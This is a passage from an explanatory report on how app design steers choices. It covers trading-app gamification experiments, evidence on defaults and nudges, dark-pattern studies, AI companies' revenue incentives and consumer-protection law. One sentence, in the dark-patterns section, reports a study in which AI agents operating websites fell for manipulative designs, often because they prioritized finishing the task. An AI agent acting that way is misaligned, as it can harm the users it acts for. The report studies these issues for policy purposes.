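### Was simplicity to blame?

Barber and colleagues think Robinhood's simplicity made its lists more influential. The app offered five charting indicators, which are statistics that traders display alongside a price graph, while its rival TD Ameritrade offered 489. People with a few short lists tend to notice the same stocks more than people with hundreds of things to look at. Barber and colleagues also say that easy ordering increases trading, and that an effortless display may encourage people to rely on intuition instead of thinking critically.

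They conclude that "both complexity and simplicity can lead investors astray". The point about complexity comes from earlier research on financial companies that use it to obscure risks and costs. The point about simplicity is plausible, but their tests support it only indirectly. The cutoff test compares stocks on the list with stocks off it, inside the same simple app. It shows that the way a company displays information can change what people buy, even when the information is accurate and available elsewhere. It doesn't show that the list would have attracted fewer buyers in an app with 489 indicators.

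### Experiments with random assignment

Researchers can avoid the problem of who chooses which app by running an experiment that assigns people to a design at random. The Ontario Securities Commission, the Canadian province's investment regulator, has done this three times with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy.

In the first experiment, reported in the Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), 2,430 Canadians each received $10,000 in play money, which they could use to trade six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks. They earned more real money if their portfolio ended up worth more. One group received points for buying and selling, although the points were worth almost nothing. Another group saw a list of the most-traded stocks, and a control group got neither.

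The second experiment, in the Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited*, used the same set-up in 2024 with 3,509 people and tested four social features:

- a feed of posts by other (fictitious) traders
- a table showing how many people had bought and sold each stock
- "copy trading", which showed the exact trades of a supposedly successful user so that people could imitate them
- a leaderboard that ranked people by their weekly returns

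In the first three, the researchers promoted particular stocks each week, for instance by having a fictitious user post that one was doing well.

In the British experiment, which is the largest, Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (*Digital engagement practices*, 2024) gave 9,140 people 50 pence each to invest in a mock app for five minutes. Every trade after the initial investment cost 2% of its value, and prices moved unpredictably around a fixed rate of growth, so the best strategy was to invest everything at the start and leave it alone. Participants could also switch to a dull typing task that paid a penny for each short string of characters they copied correctly. One group received a notification about price movements every 15 seconds. Another earned points for buying, which raised their chance of winning £10, though this chance was worth only a tenth of a penny on average. A third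 group saw a leaderboard, and the fourth saw prices that flashed red and green.

The table shows the main results relative to a control group that saw none of these features. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Feature | Experiment | Number of trades | What people traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Ontario Securities Commission, 2022 | 39% more | No difference in trading of the most-traded stocks |
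| Top-traded list | Ontario Securities Commission, 2022 | No increase | 14% more likely to trade the listed stocks |
| Social feed | Ontario Securities Commission, 2024 | No clear change (11% fewer) | 12% more trading in promoted stocks |
| Table of buyers and sellers | Ontario Securities Commission, 2024 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Copy trading | Ontario Securities Commission, 2024 | No clear change | 18% more trading in promoted stocks |
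| Leaderboard | Ontario Securities Commission, 2024 | 14% fewer | Not measured |
| Points and prize draw | Gathergood and colleagues, 2024 | 12% more | 2 percentage points more of trades in the riskiest investments |
| Notifications | Gathergood and colleagues, 2024 | 11% more | 3.5 percentage points more of trades in the riskiest investments |
| Leaderboard | Gathergood and colleagues, 2024 | No clear change | No clear change |
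| Flashing prices | Gathergood and colleagues, 2024 | No clear change | No clear change |

Rewards for trading made people trade more in experiments in both Britain and Ontario, even when the rewards were nearly worthless. The effect was much smaller in Britain. Gathergood and colleagues suggest this may be because trades carried a fee there but not in Ontario's 2022 experiment. If so, abolishing commissions may have made users of apps like Robinhood more susceptible to this kind of feature. But the experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

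Lists, feeds and copy trading mostly changed what people bought and sold. The trader people could copy made 22 trades, more than the control group's average of 18, but people who saw those trades didn't trade more overall. They seem to have copied trades in place of ones they would have made anyway. Points and notifications are therefore the more obvious source of extra revenue for a broker that earns money on each order.

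The Ontario Securities Commission thinks some social features worked better than others because they took less effort to follow. Copy trading showed people exactly what to buy and how much, the feed was a little vaguer, and people had to draw their own conclusions from the table of buyers and sellers. The effects were largest for copy trading and smallest for the table, which would support this explanation, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and didn't vary effort separately. They also displayed the table in a deliberately neutral way, without the colors or ordering that a real app might use.

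The biggest surprise was that the leaderboard made people trade less, when the researchers had expected competition to make them trade more. People near the top and bottom of the board had traded less, and people in the middle had traded more. The leaders may have been protecting their position, and those at the bottom may have given up. But the pattern may have another cause, because the researchers did not assign positions at random. A person's place depended on their returns, which depended partly on how they traded. In Britain, a leaderboard had no clear effect on the number of trades but led people to buy 6% more shares.

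The evidence against Robinhood's confetti, its most ridiculed feature, is weaker than the evidence against its notifications. A regulator that judged features by how childish they looked could easily pick the wrong ones. Gathergood and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment, commissioned by the French financial regulator, in which confetti and encouraging messages had no effect on how much risk people took. They also cite an experiment by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican in which people traded 5.2% more when shown celebratory messages and badges. The increase was 12.5% among people who said they preferred such platforms, who also tended to know less about finance.

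In the British experiment, too, some groups were easier to influence. Flashing prices and the leaderboard increased trading more among people with little financial knowledge than among others, while notifications and the prize draw affected women more than men. People under 35 ended up with riskier portfolios when they saw any feature except flashing prices.

### The same features, used to help

The Ontario Securities Commission (2026) tested in its third experiment whether similar features could improve people's investments. More than 4,000 Canadians invested $10,000 in play money across eight stocks. The researchers tried four ways of encouraging them to diversify, which means spreading money across several investments to reduce risk. They showed people a live diversification score out of 100, set them goals, ranked them on a leaderboard by their scores, or awarded them badges.

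All four features raised diversification, by 3.5% to 4.5%. According to TradeInformer's *Canadian regulator's study shows gamification can improve retail investor behaviour*, the choice of feature mattered less than drawing attention to diversification. The score worked particularly well for high-risk investors who had started with most of their money in a few stocks.

These gains are modest compared with the 39% increase in trading from points, although the two percentages measure different things. The experiment shows that a badge or a leaderboard isn't harmful in itself. A leaderboard rewards caution if it ranks people by diversification, but luck and risk-taking if it ranks them by last week's profits. A broker that earns money from frequent trading has more reason to rank people by profits.

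The Canadian report also reviewed ways to limit the harm from such features. It found that added friction, such as a confirmation step before a high-risk trade, may help people decide more deliberately, according to a law firm's summary of the report, Borden Ladner Gervais' *OSC's Latest Report On Gamification* (2026). The report recommends more research before anyone relies on this finding.

### How much do experiments with small stakes prove?

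The participants in these experiments had almost nothing to lose. In Ontario's 2024 experiment, the most they could earn by investing well was an extra $1.10. People may press buttons out of curiosity when little or no real money is involved, but might ignore the same notification if their savings were at stake. Five minutes is also too short to show whether the effect of a prize draw wears off.

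Other simplifications probably made the effects smaller. People in the Canadian experiment had to copy trades by hand, which real apps can do automatically. The British experiment tested each feature separately, but a real app may use half a dozen together for years. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what happens in any particular app, and they could be too high or too low.

The evidence from real customers mostly agrees with the experiments on the direction of the effects. Gathergood and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Moss, which found that notifications about 5% price movements made Robinhood's customers trade 25% more just after the notifications arrived. They also cite research on a large broker's records in which notifications led customers to trade with more borrowed money. The cutoff test at $300 million, which also involved real money, agrees with Ontario's result for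 top-traded lists. It seems fairly safe to conclude that lists influence which stocks people buy and that notifications can make them trade more.

### Did customers lose money?

It is harder to show that these changes left people worse off. The Canadian researchers argue that promoted stocks are dangerous because investors who crowd into popular stocks earn lower returns, but the claim about returns comes from other research, including the study of Robinhood. In their own experiments, they mainly measured how people traded.

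The British experiment found no significant difference in returns between the groups, but this is weak evidence that the features were harmless. The prize draw led to about 1.6 extra trades per person, and each extra trade was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower, so the expected loss was less than 0.2 points. Luck made returns vary so much that, with roughly 1,800 people in each group, a difference would have had to be about 2 points to stand out from chance.

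The clearer loss was in the typing task. People who saw any of the four features completed 8% to 25% fewer items than the control group, which cost each person roughly 1 to 4 pence. By comparison, 0.2% of their 50 pence is a tenth of a penny. Even flashing prices and the leaderboard, which didn't clearly increase the number of trades, took people's attention away from paid work. None of the features led people to look up risk and past performance more often, and people who saw flashing prices did so about 10% less.

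Barber and colleagues found much larger losses among Robinhood's real customers. They picked out the stocks with the most extreme daily percentage jumps in Robinhood holders, about nine a day and 4,884 cases in all. These stocks rose by an average of 14% on the day of the jump, then did 4.7% worse than the market over the next 20 trading days, or about a month. Bigger jumps in holders were followed by bigger losses, averaging 19.6% in the 45 cases where the number of holders grew by at least 750% in a day.

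Some customers bought early and sold near the top, but their gains didn't offset the other customers' losses. Across purchases and sales before, during and after each rush, Robinhood's customers as a group lost an average of 4.3%.

The 4.7% figure covers all the rushes, whatever caused them, so it doesn't measure the effect of the "Top Movers" list alone. Many customers also got ideas from online forums such as Reddit's WallStreetBets. About 73% of the rushes also appeared in the trading of retail investors in general, although that measure includes Robinhood's own customers. The losses occurred only in companies worth less than $1 billion, where small investors can move the price. Nobody has calculated how much smaller the losses would have been without the list.

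Robinhood didn't collect this money either. Much of it presumably went to people who sold at the inflated prices, including short sellers, who profit when a price falls and were unusually active in these stocks. Robinhood earned only what trading firms paid it for the extra orders, which could be far less than its customers lost.

Welch (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, reached a much more positive conclusion using the same user counts. Welch built an imaginary portfolio that held stocks according to their popularity on Robinhood, and found that from mid-2018 to mid-2020 it earned more than its level of risk would explain. Robinhood's customers had mostly bought large, heavily traded companies. When the market crashed in March 2020, they bought more and profited from the recovery.

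The two findings are compatible, because the rushes involved a small part of what Robinhood's customers owned. At nine rushes a day, up to 180 stocks at any time would have had one in the past month. With about 2,500 holders each, these stocks would make up around 3% of the 15 million holdings on the app on an average day. If all holdings are the same size, a 4.7% loss on 3% of them is about 0.14% of the total, which gains in large companies' shares would easily outweigh in a good year. Barber and colleagues also found that Robinhood's customers as a whole did not reliably do better or worse than standard benchmarks.

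Welch's result therefore counts against the idea that Robinhood's typical customer was being fleeced. It is weaker evidence about individuals because, as the UCLA Anderson Review notes in its summary of the research, the data can't show whether someone owned one share of a winner and 1,000 shares of a loser. It also compares Robinhood's customers with the market, but measuring the effect of the design would require knowing how the same customers would have done with a different app. Customers could have beaten the market and still lost money because of a list in the app.

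### People who would not have invested otherwise

A simple app may also do some good by persuading people to invest money they would otherwise have kept in cash. Barber and colleagues accept this, and they expect the first-time investors, who made up half of Robinhood's 13 million users by 2020, to benefit in the long run from owning shares. For someone who keeps a diversified portfolio for decades, that benefit could easily outweigh a few bad purchases from a list.

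Whether a trading app helps or harms a customer depends on what they would have done without it. Gathergood and colleagues note that some customers of the apps with the most features might otherwise have turned to online gambling, where people lose money much faster. Even a badly designed trading app could be an improvement for them, but the same features might only add risk for someone who would otherwise have used a plainer app.

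The experiments can't settle this, because everyone in them had already agreed to trade. The British researchers say they left this question open, along with whether such features lead people to deposit more money. A company could find out by running an A/B test on its sign-up page and app, then comparing everyone's finances a few years later, including those of people who never opened an account.

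## How far do defaults, effort and display order move choices?

Most research on defaults, effort and display order comes from outside trading apps, including studies of pension plans, college aid forms and ticket sites. In these settings, researchers could sometimes change one thing and watch what people did. Some of the effects they found are very large. It is less clear whether the typical effect is large, and since 2022 psychologists have argued about whether it differs from zero.

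### Defaults

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that changed the default in its retirement savings plan. New employees had previously had to sign up, but the company began enrolling them unless they opted out. Participation was 86% among people hired after the change and 49% among people hired in the year before it, even though the earlier group had had more time to join.

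The company had also preset a contribution of 3% of pay and a cautious fund. Few employees hired earlier had chosen that combination, but a substantial fraction of the new ones kept it. So the default got more people to save, but it probably led some to save less than they would have chosen for themselves.

Madrian and Shea thought that inertia and implied advice were both at work. Opting out takes a little effort, so people put it off, and employees may have assumed that the company had picked a sensible option for them. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) lists further explanations from the research, including that people treat the default as a reference point, so leaving it feels like a loss.

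In the early 1990s, New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers pay less for car insurance if they gave up part of their right to sue after an accident. In New Jersey the cheaper policy was the default, and only about 20% of drivers paid extra for the full right. In Pennsylvania the full right was the default, and about 75% kept it, as Eric Johnson and colleagues reported in 1993. Inertia could explain much of this gap, and the two states' drivers may have differed in other ways.

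Why people keep a default affects which interventions are likely to work. A reminder or an easier opt-out should weaken inertia, but neither would do much for someone who took the default as advice.

### Effort, order and late prices

A few minutes of paperwork can affect whether someone goes to college. In a study by Eric Bettinger and colleagues (2012), staff at the tax preparation company H&R Block helped randomly chosen low-income families apply for college aid, filling in much of the government form from the family's tax return. Among high school seniors whose families got this help, 36% completed two years of college in the next three years, compared with 28% of the control group. A group that received only information about the aid did no better than the control group.

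Research on food has found a similar pattern. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools results from many others) in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive pictures.

The effect of order is harder to study, because people who make lists usually put the best or most popular items first. But a weekly email from the US National Bureau of Economic Research listed new papers in an order unrelated to their quality. In *It's Good to Be First*, Daniel Feenberg and colleagues (2017) found that the paper at the top was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and cited over the next two years. Many of the readers were professional economists choosing what to read for their own work, so expertise evidently doesn't remove the effect.

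In *The Power of Rankings*, Raluca Ursu (2018) used searches on the travel site Expedia that listed hotels in random order. Hotels near the top got more clicks, but once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position did not affect whether they booked it. If that holds generally, order matters mainly because people never look at some options, and it should matter most when an interface shows very few options.

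A seller can also show part of a price late. StubHub was the ticket reseller mentioned earlier, whose customers spent over 20% more when it hid its fees until the end. Tom Blake and colleagues (2021) analyzed that experiment in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. Customers who saw the fees late were about 14% more likely to buy. They also chose better and more expensive seats, which accounted for at least 28% of the difference in revenue. Experienced customers spent more too, so not knowing about the fees can't fully explain the effect. Blake and colleagues think late fees make it difficult to compare tickets while choosing.

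### How large is the average effect?

Famous studies may not be typical, because they became famous partly for finding an effect. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 440 effects from over 200 studies. After a correction to the data, the average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. If half of people would otherwise choose an option, an effect of that size would raise the share to about two-thirds. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had larger effects than changes to the information people received.

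Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and this publication bias can make nudges look more powerful than they are. Suppose 100 research teams test the same nudge, which really raises sign-ups from 25% to 27%, and each team has 200 people per group. In groups that small, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 4 percentage points either way, so a team needs a difference of nearly 9 points to reach statistical significance. About seven teams will get one. If journals publish only those seven, readers will see an average effect of about 10 points, five times the true effect, even though nobody cheated. With 20,000 people per group, almost every team would find a significant effect close to 2 points, and the published average would be about right.

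One sign of publication bias is that small studies report bigger effects than large ones. Mertens and colleagues found that pattern but mostly treated the bias as moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, called it severe. They combined several correction methods, giving more weight to those that fitted the data best, and the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. An effect of 0.04 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 52%.

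Their title overstates their results. They found evidence against an average effect for nudges that only provide information. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, they estimated an average effect of 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and called the evidence undecided. They also accepted that some nudges might work even where the average effect was zero.

Replication Index's blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) raises a further objection to the correction methods, which assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve centers on zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire. Since about 91% of the effects in the data are positive, researchers must then have left most of those failures unpublished. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little, with a few doing a lot and not many backfiring. The published results alone can't distinguish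 these two explanations.

Later estimates also depend heavily on the method. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that pooled 14 meta-analyses and found an average effect of 0.27. One correction for bias raised it to 0.29, and another cut it to almost exactly zero. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses, which also covered financial incentives and training, and estimated an effect of 0.063 after correction.

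*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) takes a more direct approach by analysing 126 trials whose failures were all recorded. The trials covered 23 million people and were run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for governments. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points in these trials, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The 1.4-point estimate may still be slightly too high, since *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* later found signs of selective reporting in the nudge units' trials as well.

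However, DellaVigna and Linos left out changes of default, so their 1.4-point estimate mostly describes gentler measures such as reworded letters and reminders. Defaults seem to have the best support of any of these mechanisms. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) otherwise share Maier's skepticism but name defaults as an exception. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) say the same of defaults and of making things easier to do, and they argue that the overall average is meaningless. They point out that Maier and colleagues' estimate of zero for financial nudges covers both a preset insurance policy and a reminder that a borrower had signed an honor code. The evidence on display order and on prices revealed late comes from fewer studies, but the StubHub experiment was very large and used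 real purchases.

The average is also a poor guide to what a company can achieve by testing many versions of a page and keeping the best one. With 10 million customers, even an effect of 1.4 percentage points amounts to 140,000 people.

### Experiments on dark patterns

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested designs meant to mislead people, whereas policy researchers usually test designs they hope will help. In an online survey, they offered American adults a dubious identity-theft protection plan. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, respondents believed their own money was at stake, although the researchers never took payment and explained the deception afterwards.

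One group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining. A mild version labelled the "accept" button "recommended" and made people click through more screens to decline. An aggressive version added pages of warnings that people couldn't skip straight away, and a confusingly worded final question.

| Version | Share who accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% |
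| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% |

People who saw the dark patterns were about as likely to accept at $8.99 a month as at $2.99.

People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version than people with more. The aggressive version made people angry, and more of them quit the survey. Those who quit were probably among the least willing to buy, so the 42% may be somewhat too high. The mild version caused no comparable backlash, even though it more than doubled take-up. A company that wants to keep its customers might prefer the mild version, and a regulator that relies on complaints would be less likely to hear about it.

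In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues tested the claim by skeptics of regulation that people who care about privacy will protect themselves. They built privacy settings for a mock video-streaming site and asked people to protect their privacy as much as possible. Preselected options, confusing wording and extra steps still led many of them to give up data, even though they understood the goal. But when people could easily see an option to stop the site selling their data, a large majority used it, so most of them had a preference that the other designs obstructed.

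The results are less clear for cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask for permission to track visitors to a website. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025, first published in a journal in 2021) tested defaults, button appearance and extra steps. In the first experiment, most people agreed to tracking whatever the banner looked like, so dark patterns that pushed them to agree had little room to make a difference. The second experiment used the same techniques to favor privacy, and both the default and the extra steps moved people towards refusing.

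The first result may not be reassuring, because people who have clicked "accept" thousands of times may do it by habit. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) raises this problem and notes that many such experiments have small samples. It adds that participants may share data more freely because they expect researchers to protect it.

Some newer experiments cover more kinds of design but provide less evidence about steering. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 16 dark patterns on people and on AI agents that operate websites for them. Both often fell for the designs, people largely out of habit and agents often because they prioritized finishing the task. But under the study's strict scoring, someone asked to buy staples failed if they chose a product marked as low in stock, even if they would have chosen it anyway. When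 a site demanded registration, the only way to pass was to abandon the task.

In *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios* (2025), 74 people watched videos simulating the view through glasses that overlay digital images on the street. Dark patterns made them less comfortable and less willing to use such glasses. These results reflect how people feel when they notice manipulation, so they may not predict how people respond to designs they don't notice.

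### Why disclosure often fails, and when a forced choice helps

Telling people about a default may not reduce its influence. Bruns and colleagues pooled 23 publications, covering 15,855 people, that compared nudges with and without a notice disclosing them. About 88% of the results concerned defaults. On average, the notice did not weaken the nudge and may have made it slightly stronger, though that increase disappeared in some of their checks.

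Telling people about a default may not weaken its effect, because the box stays ticked and they still have to act to change it. A reader who took the default as advice may find the advice more convincing when the company explains it. Conti and colleagues cite research in which people's susceptibility to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether the nudge was disclosed.

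This evidence is limited. Only two of the 23 publications reported field experiments, and none concerned financial decisions. Some of the notices included an explicit request to help the researchers, which a company could hardly make. A notice with the wording "we earn more if you leave this on" might have quite a different effect.

Another remedy is to remove the default and make everyone choose. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Gabriel Carroll and colleagues (2009) studied a company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees stayed out unless they signed up. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a forced choice works best when people tend to procrastinate and want different things, since no single default would suit them all. If people understand little about the decision, a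 well-chosen default may serve them better.

People may stay with a default partly because they haven't tried the alternative. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,354 American desktop users. Requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised the market share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers changed other Google users' default to Bing, many never changed it back, which suggests that they weren't paying much attention. The researchers offered another group $10 to try Bing for a short period. According to Knowledge at Wharton, 58% of them switched, and a third of those stayed with Bing afterwards, many because they had got used to it or found it better than they expected.

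A choice screen therefore helps people who have a preference but haven't acted on it, which was apparently true of many of the new employees. It does little for people whose preference is based on a mistaken belief about a product they have never used.

### Every interface has some default

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the word "nudge", point out that every product has some choice architecture. The fact that a product has a default or a ranked list therefore doesn't show whether it works against its users.

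An experiment that Simmons and colleagues discuss shows how hard it can be to define a neutral version. Researchers asked 750 people to choose dinner from a restaurant menu. People were less likely to choose a vegetarian dish when the menu listed those dishes in a separate section. Mertens and colleagues counted this as a nudge that backfired, but the same result would have counted as a success if the researchers had started with the separate section and then mixed the dishes together. The "control" menu was also one of many possible arrangements, and it happened to list a vegetarian dish first.

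A company can't be faulted just for having a default, since it has to choose one, but some defaults can still be worse for users than others. StubHub had to show its fees somewhere, and it chose the place that made customers spend more.

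## How far does the comparison with trading apps hold for AI?

Robinhood earned more when its customers traded more, and it earned more per trade by accepting worse prices for them. Whether an AI company has similar reasons to work against its users depends largely on how it charges them.

Critics' common assumption that technology companies want as much of people's time as they can get fits a free chatbot with ads quite well, but it fits a flat subscription badly, because each answer adds to the company's computing costs and brings in no extra revenue. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulative and addictive designs to business models driven by engagement, meaning the time and attention that users give a product. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* makes a similar argument about services funded by advertising or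 data sales.

### How AI companies earn their money

The table shows what tends to raise profit under five ways of charging. Many companies combine several of them.

| Source of income | More use | Costlier use | A particular choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Lowers profit, unless it persuades the customer to renew or upgrade | Lowers profit | Raises profit if the customer picks a plan with a higher margin |
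| Payment by use | Raises profit if the price exceeds the cost | Raises profit if the costlier model has a higher margin | Raises profit if the customer picks that model |
| Advertising | Usually raises profit, since there are more chances to show an ad | Raises profit only if better answers make the ads worth more | Raises profit if the user clicks or buys |
| Commission on sales | Raises profit only if it leads to purchases | Raises profit only if it leads to purchases | Raises profit if the user buys from a seller that pays |
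| Dearer bundle | Lowers profit once the customer has paid | Lowers profit | Raises profit if the customer accepts the bundle |

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent to answer. Someone who sends 300 messages a month leaves the company with $17, while someone who sends 3,000 costs it $10 more than they pay. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month Pro plan because people used it much more than expected. That July, Anthropic announced weekly limits on its Claude subscriptions, partly because some customers were running its coding tool around the clock.

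A company in this position can raise its price, limit use openly, or answer some messages with a cheaper model. If it sends half of the heavy user's messages to a model that costs a tenth as much, its $10 loss becomes a $3.50 profit. The user may not know which model is answering. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a faster model and a slower, more careful one. The switching software broke down for part of a day, and Altman said afterwards that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He described it as a fault, not a way to save money, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

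Quietly using a cheaper model would resemble Robinhood's poor trade execution much more than its confetti. Users would get less for their money without being able to see the difference, but their choices wouldn't be steered. Under a flat plan, the company benefits most from subscribers who keep paying and use the service little, though it also has some reason to encourage use, since people cancel subscriptions they never open.

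Payment by use is closer to a commission on each trade. Businesses that build products on AI models usually pay by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. If a token sells for more than it costs to produce, a longer answer earns the seller more, and the seller's own model determines the length, whereas a broker needs the customer to place each trade. But a business can check its bill and run the same task on a rival's model, which ordinary users seldom do.

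Advertising and sales commissions are the closest match to payment for order flow, because a third party pays the company for sending it the user's business. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT's ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026, *Monetizing Intelligence*). In most campaigns, advertisers pay per click or aim for a result such as a purchase, so OpenAI's income from them depends on how users respond to ads as well as how long they stay.

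A company that sells a more expensive bundle may need each customer to accept it only once. Australia's competition regulator, for example, accused Microsoft of hiding a cheaper plan when the company added its Copilot assistant to its Office subscriptions. After the customer has accepted, heavy use costs the company money.

Company filings show the same two tendencies. In its annual report for 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, attributed growth in search revenue partly to an increase in the number of searches. In its report for the year to June 2025, Microsoft said the cost of expanding its AI infrastructure had lowered the profit margin in its cloud business. Neither filing shows what an extra chatbot conversation earns or costs, so outsiders can't tell from them which tendency is stronger in a given product.

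### A model of ads and subscriptions

In a mathematical model from October 2026, Ji and colleagues worked out what an AI company with no competitors would do if it could combine ads with subscriptions. Users in the model differ only in how much they value good answers, which the company can't observe directly. The company offers several plans, each with its own answer quality, amount of advertising and price, and users pick the plan that suits them best or none at all.

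The benefit to a user is:

Benefit = *θ* × *q* × (1 − *δα*) − price

Here *q* is the quality the company supplies, *θ* is how much the user values quality, from 0 to 1, and *α* is the amount of advertising, also from 0 to 1. *δ* is the share of quality lost when advertising is at its maximum. Ads can lower quality by distorting a recommendation or by making people reluctant to share information the chatbot needs. In a survey of 1,000 American users that Ji and colleagues cite, 27% said they would be less willing to use personalization if ads were introduced.

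The company's advertising revenue from that user is:

Ad revenue = *λqα* + *r*(*α* − *α*²/2)

The first part of ad revenue, governed by *λ*, is the extra revenue from better answers, because a chatbot that identifies what someone needs can also show them a more relevant ad. The second part is what ads earn regardless of quality, with diminishing returns as the company shows more of them. Quality costs the company *q*²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last.

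If the company in this model sells only subscriptions, it provides nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least. They would pay something for a basic plan, but it would also tempt better-paying customers to downgrade, and the company would lose more than it gained. Ads can make the basic plan worth offering.

In one of the paper's illustrations, the maximum amount of advertising destroys 60% of quality (*δ* = 0.6, *λ* = 0.2, *r* = 0.15). The formulas then divide users into four groups:

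| Users, ranked by how much they value quality | What they get when the company adds ads | Compared with subscriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | No useful service, full advertising | No change |
| Next 42% | Better answers than before, full advertising, low price | Better off |
| Next 18% | Worse answers than before, some advertising | Worse off |
| Highest 15% | The same ad-free service at a price 5% to 8% higher | Worse off |

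The last group never sees ads but pays more because of them. Its members used to be able to threaten to move down to a decent middle plan, but the middle plans are now worse.

In this example, the share of people with a useful service rises from 50% to 75%, but everyone who gains pays something, up to about an eighth of the cheapest ad-free price. Free plans provide nothing useful in the model, so it applies most directly to cheap plans with ads, such as the ChatGPT Go plan OpenAI announced. For people who pay nothing, the model suggests that ads give the company a reason to provide better answers, while the risk of losing paying customers gives it a reason to limit the quality of those answers.

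A limit on advertising can help users, but a ban may not be the best limit. In an example where ads reduce quality by up to 90%, users' total benefit is 0.032 with unlimited ads, 0.042 with none, and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum. When ads do less damage to quality, a slightly tighter limit can leave users worse off overall, because some of them lose the service that the ads funded.

All of these numbers come from assumed values, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that company practices motivate but do not prove their assumption about better answers and ad revenue. A bigger limitation for the comparison with Robinhood is that users in the model know exactly how much the ads damage their answers, so the model has no hidden costs. If real users underestimate the damage, a company could presumably show more ads, or charge more for a plan that contains them, without losing as many customers.

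### What AI companies owe their users

An American broker owes its customers best execution, has to report where it sends their orders, and is regulated by FINRA and the SEC. AI companies have no general legal duty to use the best available model for a question or to report how often they used a cheaper one.

AI companies are subject to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in almost every industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. An AI company that told users its income came from subscriptions, while leaving out a larger income from advertisers, would take much the same risk as Robinhood did with its website. In 2024, for example, the FTC applied the ban to an AI company, DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether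 its output was as good as a lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

But deception law mostly concerns what a company says about its product. If DoNotPay had promised nothing, the FTC would have had to show that its service was unfair, which is harder. An unfair practice must cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits to customers or competition don't outweigh. A chatbot company could answer that its users were free to go elsewhere and that a cheaper model let it serve more people. The part of Robinhood's case about misleading statements would therefore carry over to AI fairly easily, but the part about poor execution might not.

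The European Union has more specific rules, but each has a gap. Its existing law on unfair commercial practices applies to any company that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based, as the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The law covers all misleading and aggressive practices, but regulators have to establish that each one is unfair. Domínguez de Olazábal argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that these complicated assessments have done little to stop dark patterns from spreading.

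Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise distort their decisions. It applies only to online platforms, services such as social networks and marketplaces that store what users provide and distribute it to the public. A chatbot that writes a private answer to one person doesn't obviously qualify. The article also excludes practices that the law on unfair commercial practices already covers.

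The EU's AI Act does apply to chatbots. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the purpose or effect of distorting people's behavior. But the ban applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In the hypothetical example of the preselected plan, 500 people each lost $3 a month, which would probably not be significant harm to any one of them, although the Act also counts harm to groups. Outside the extreme cases that the ban covers, chatbots have minimal obligations under the Act, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

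### The Digital Fairness Act

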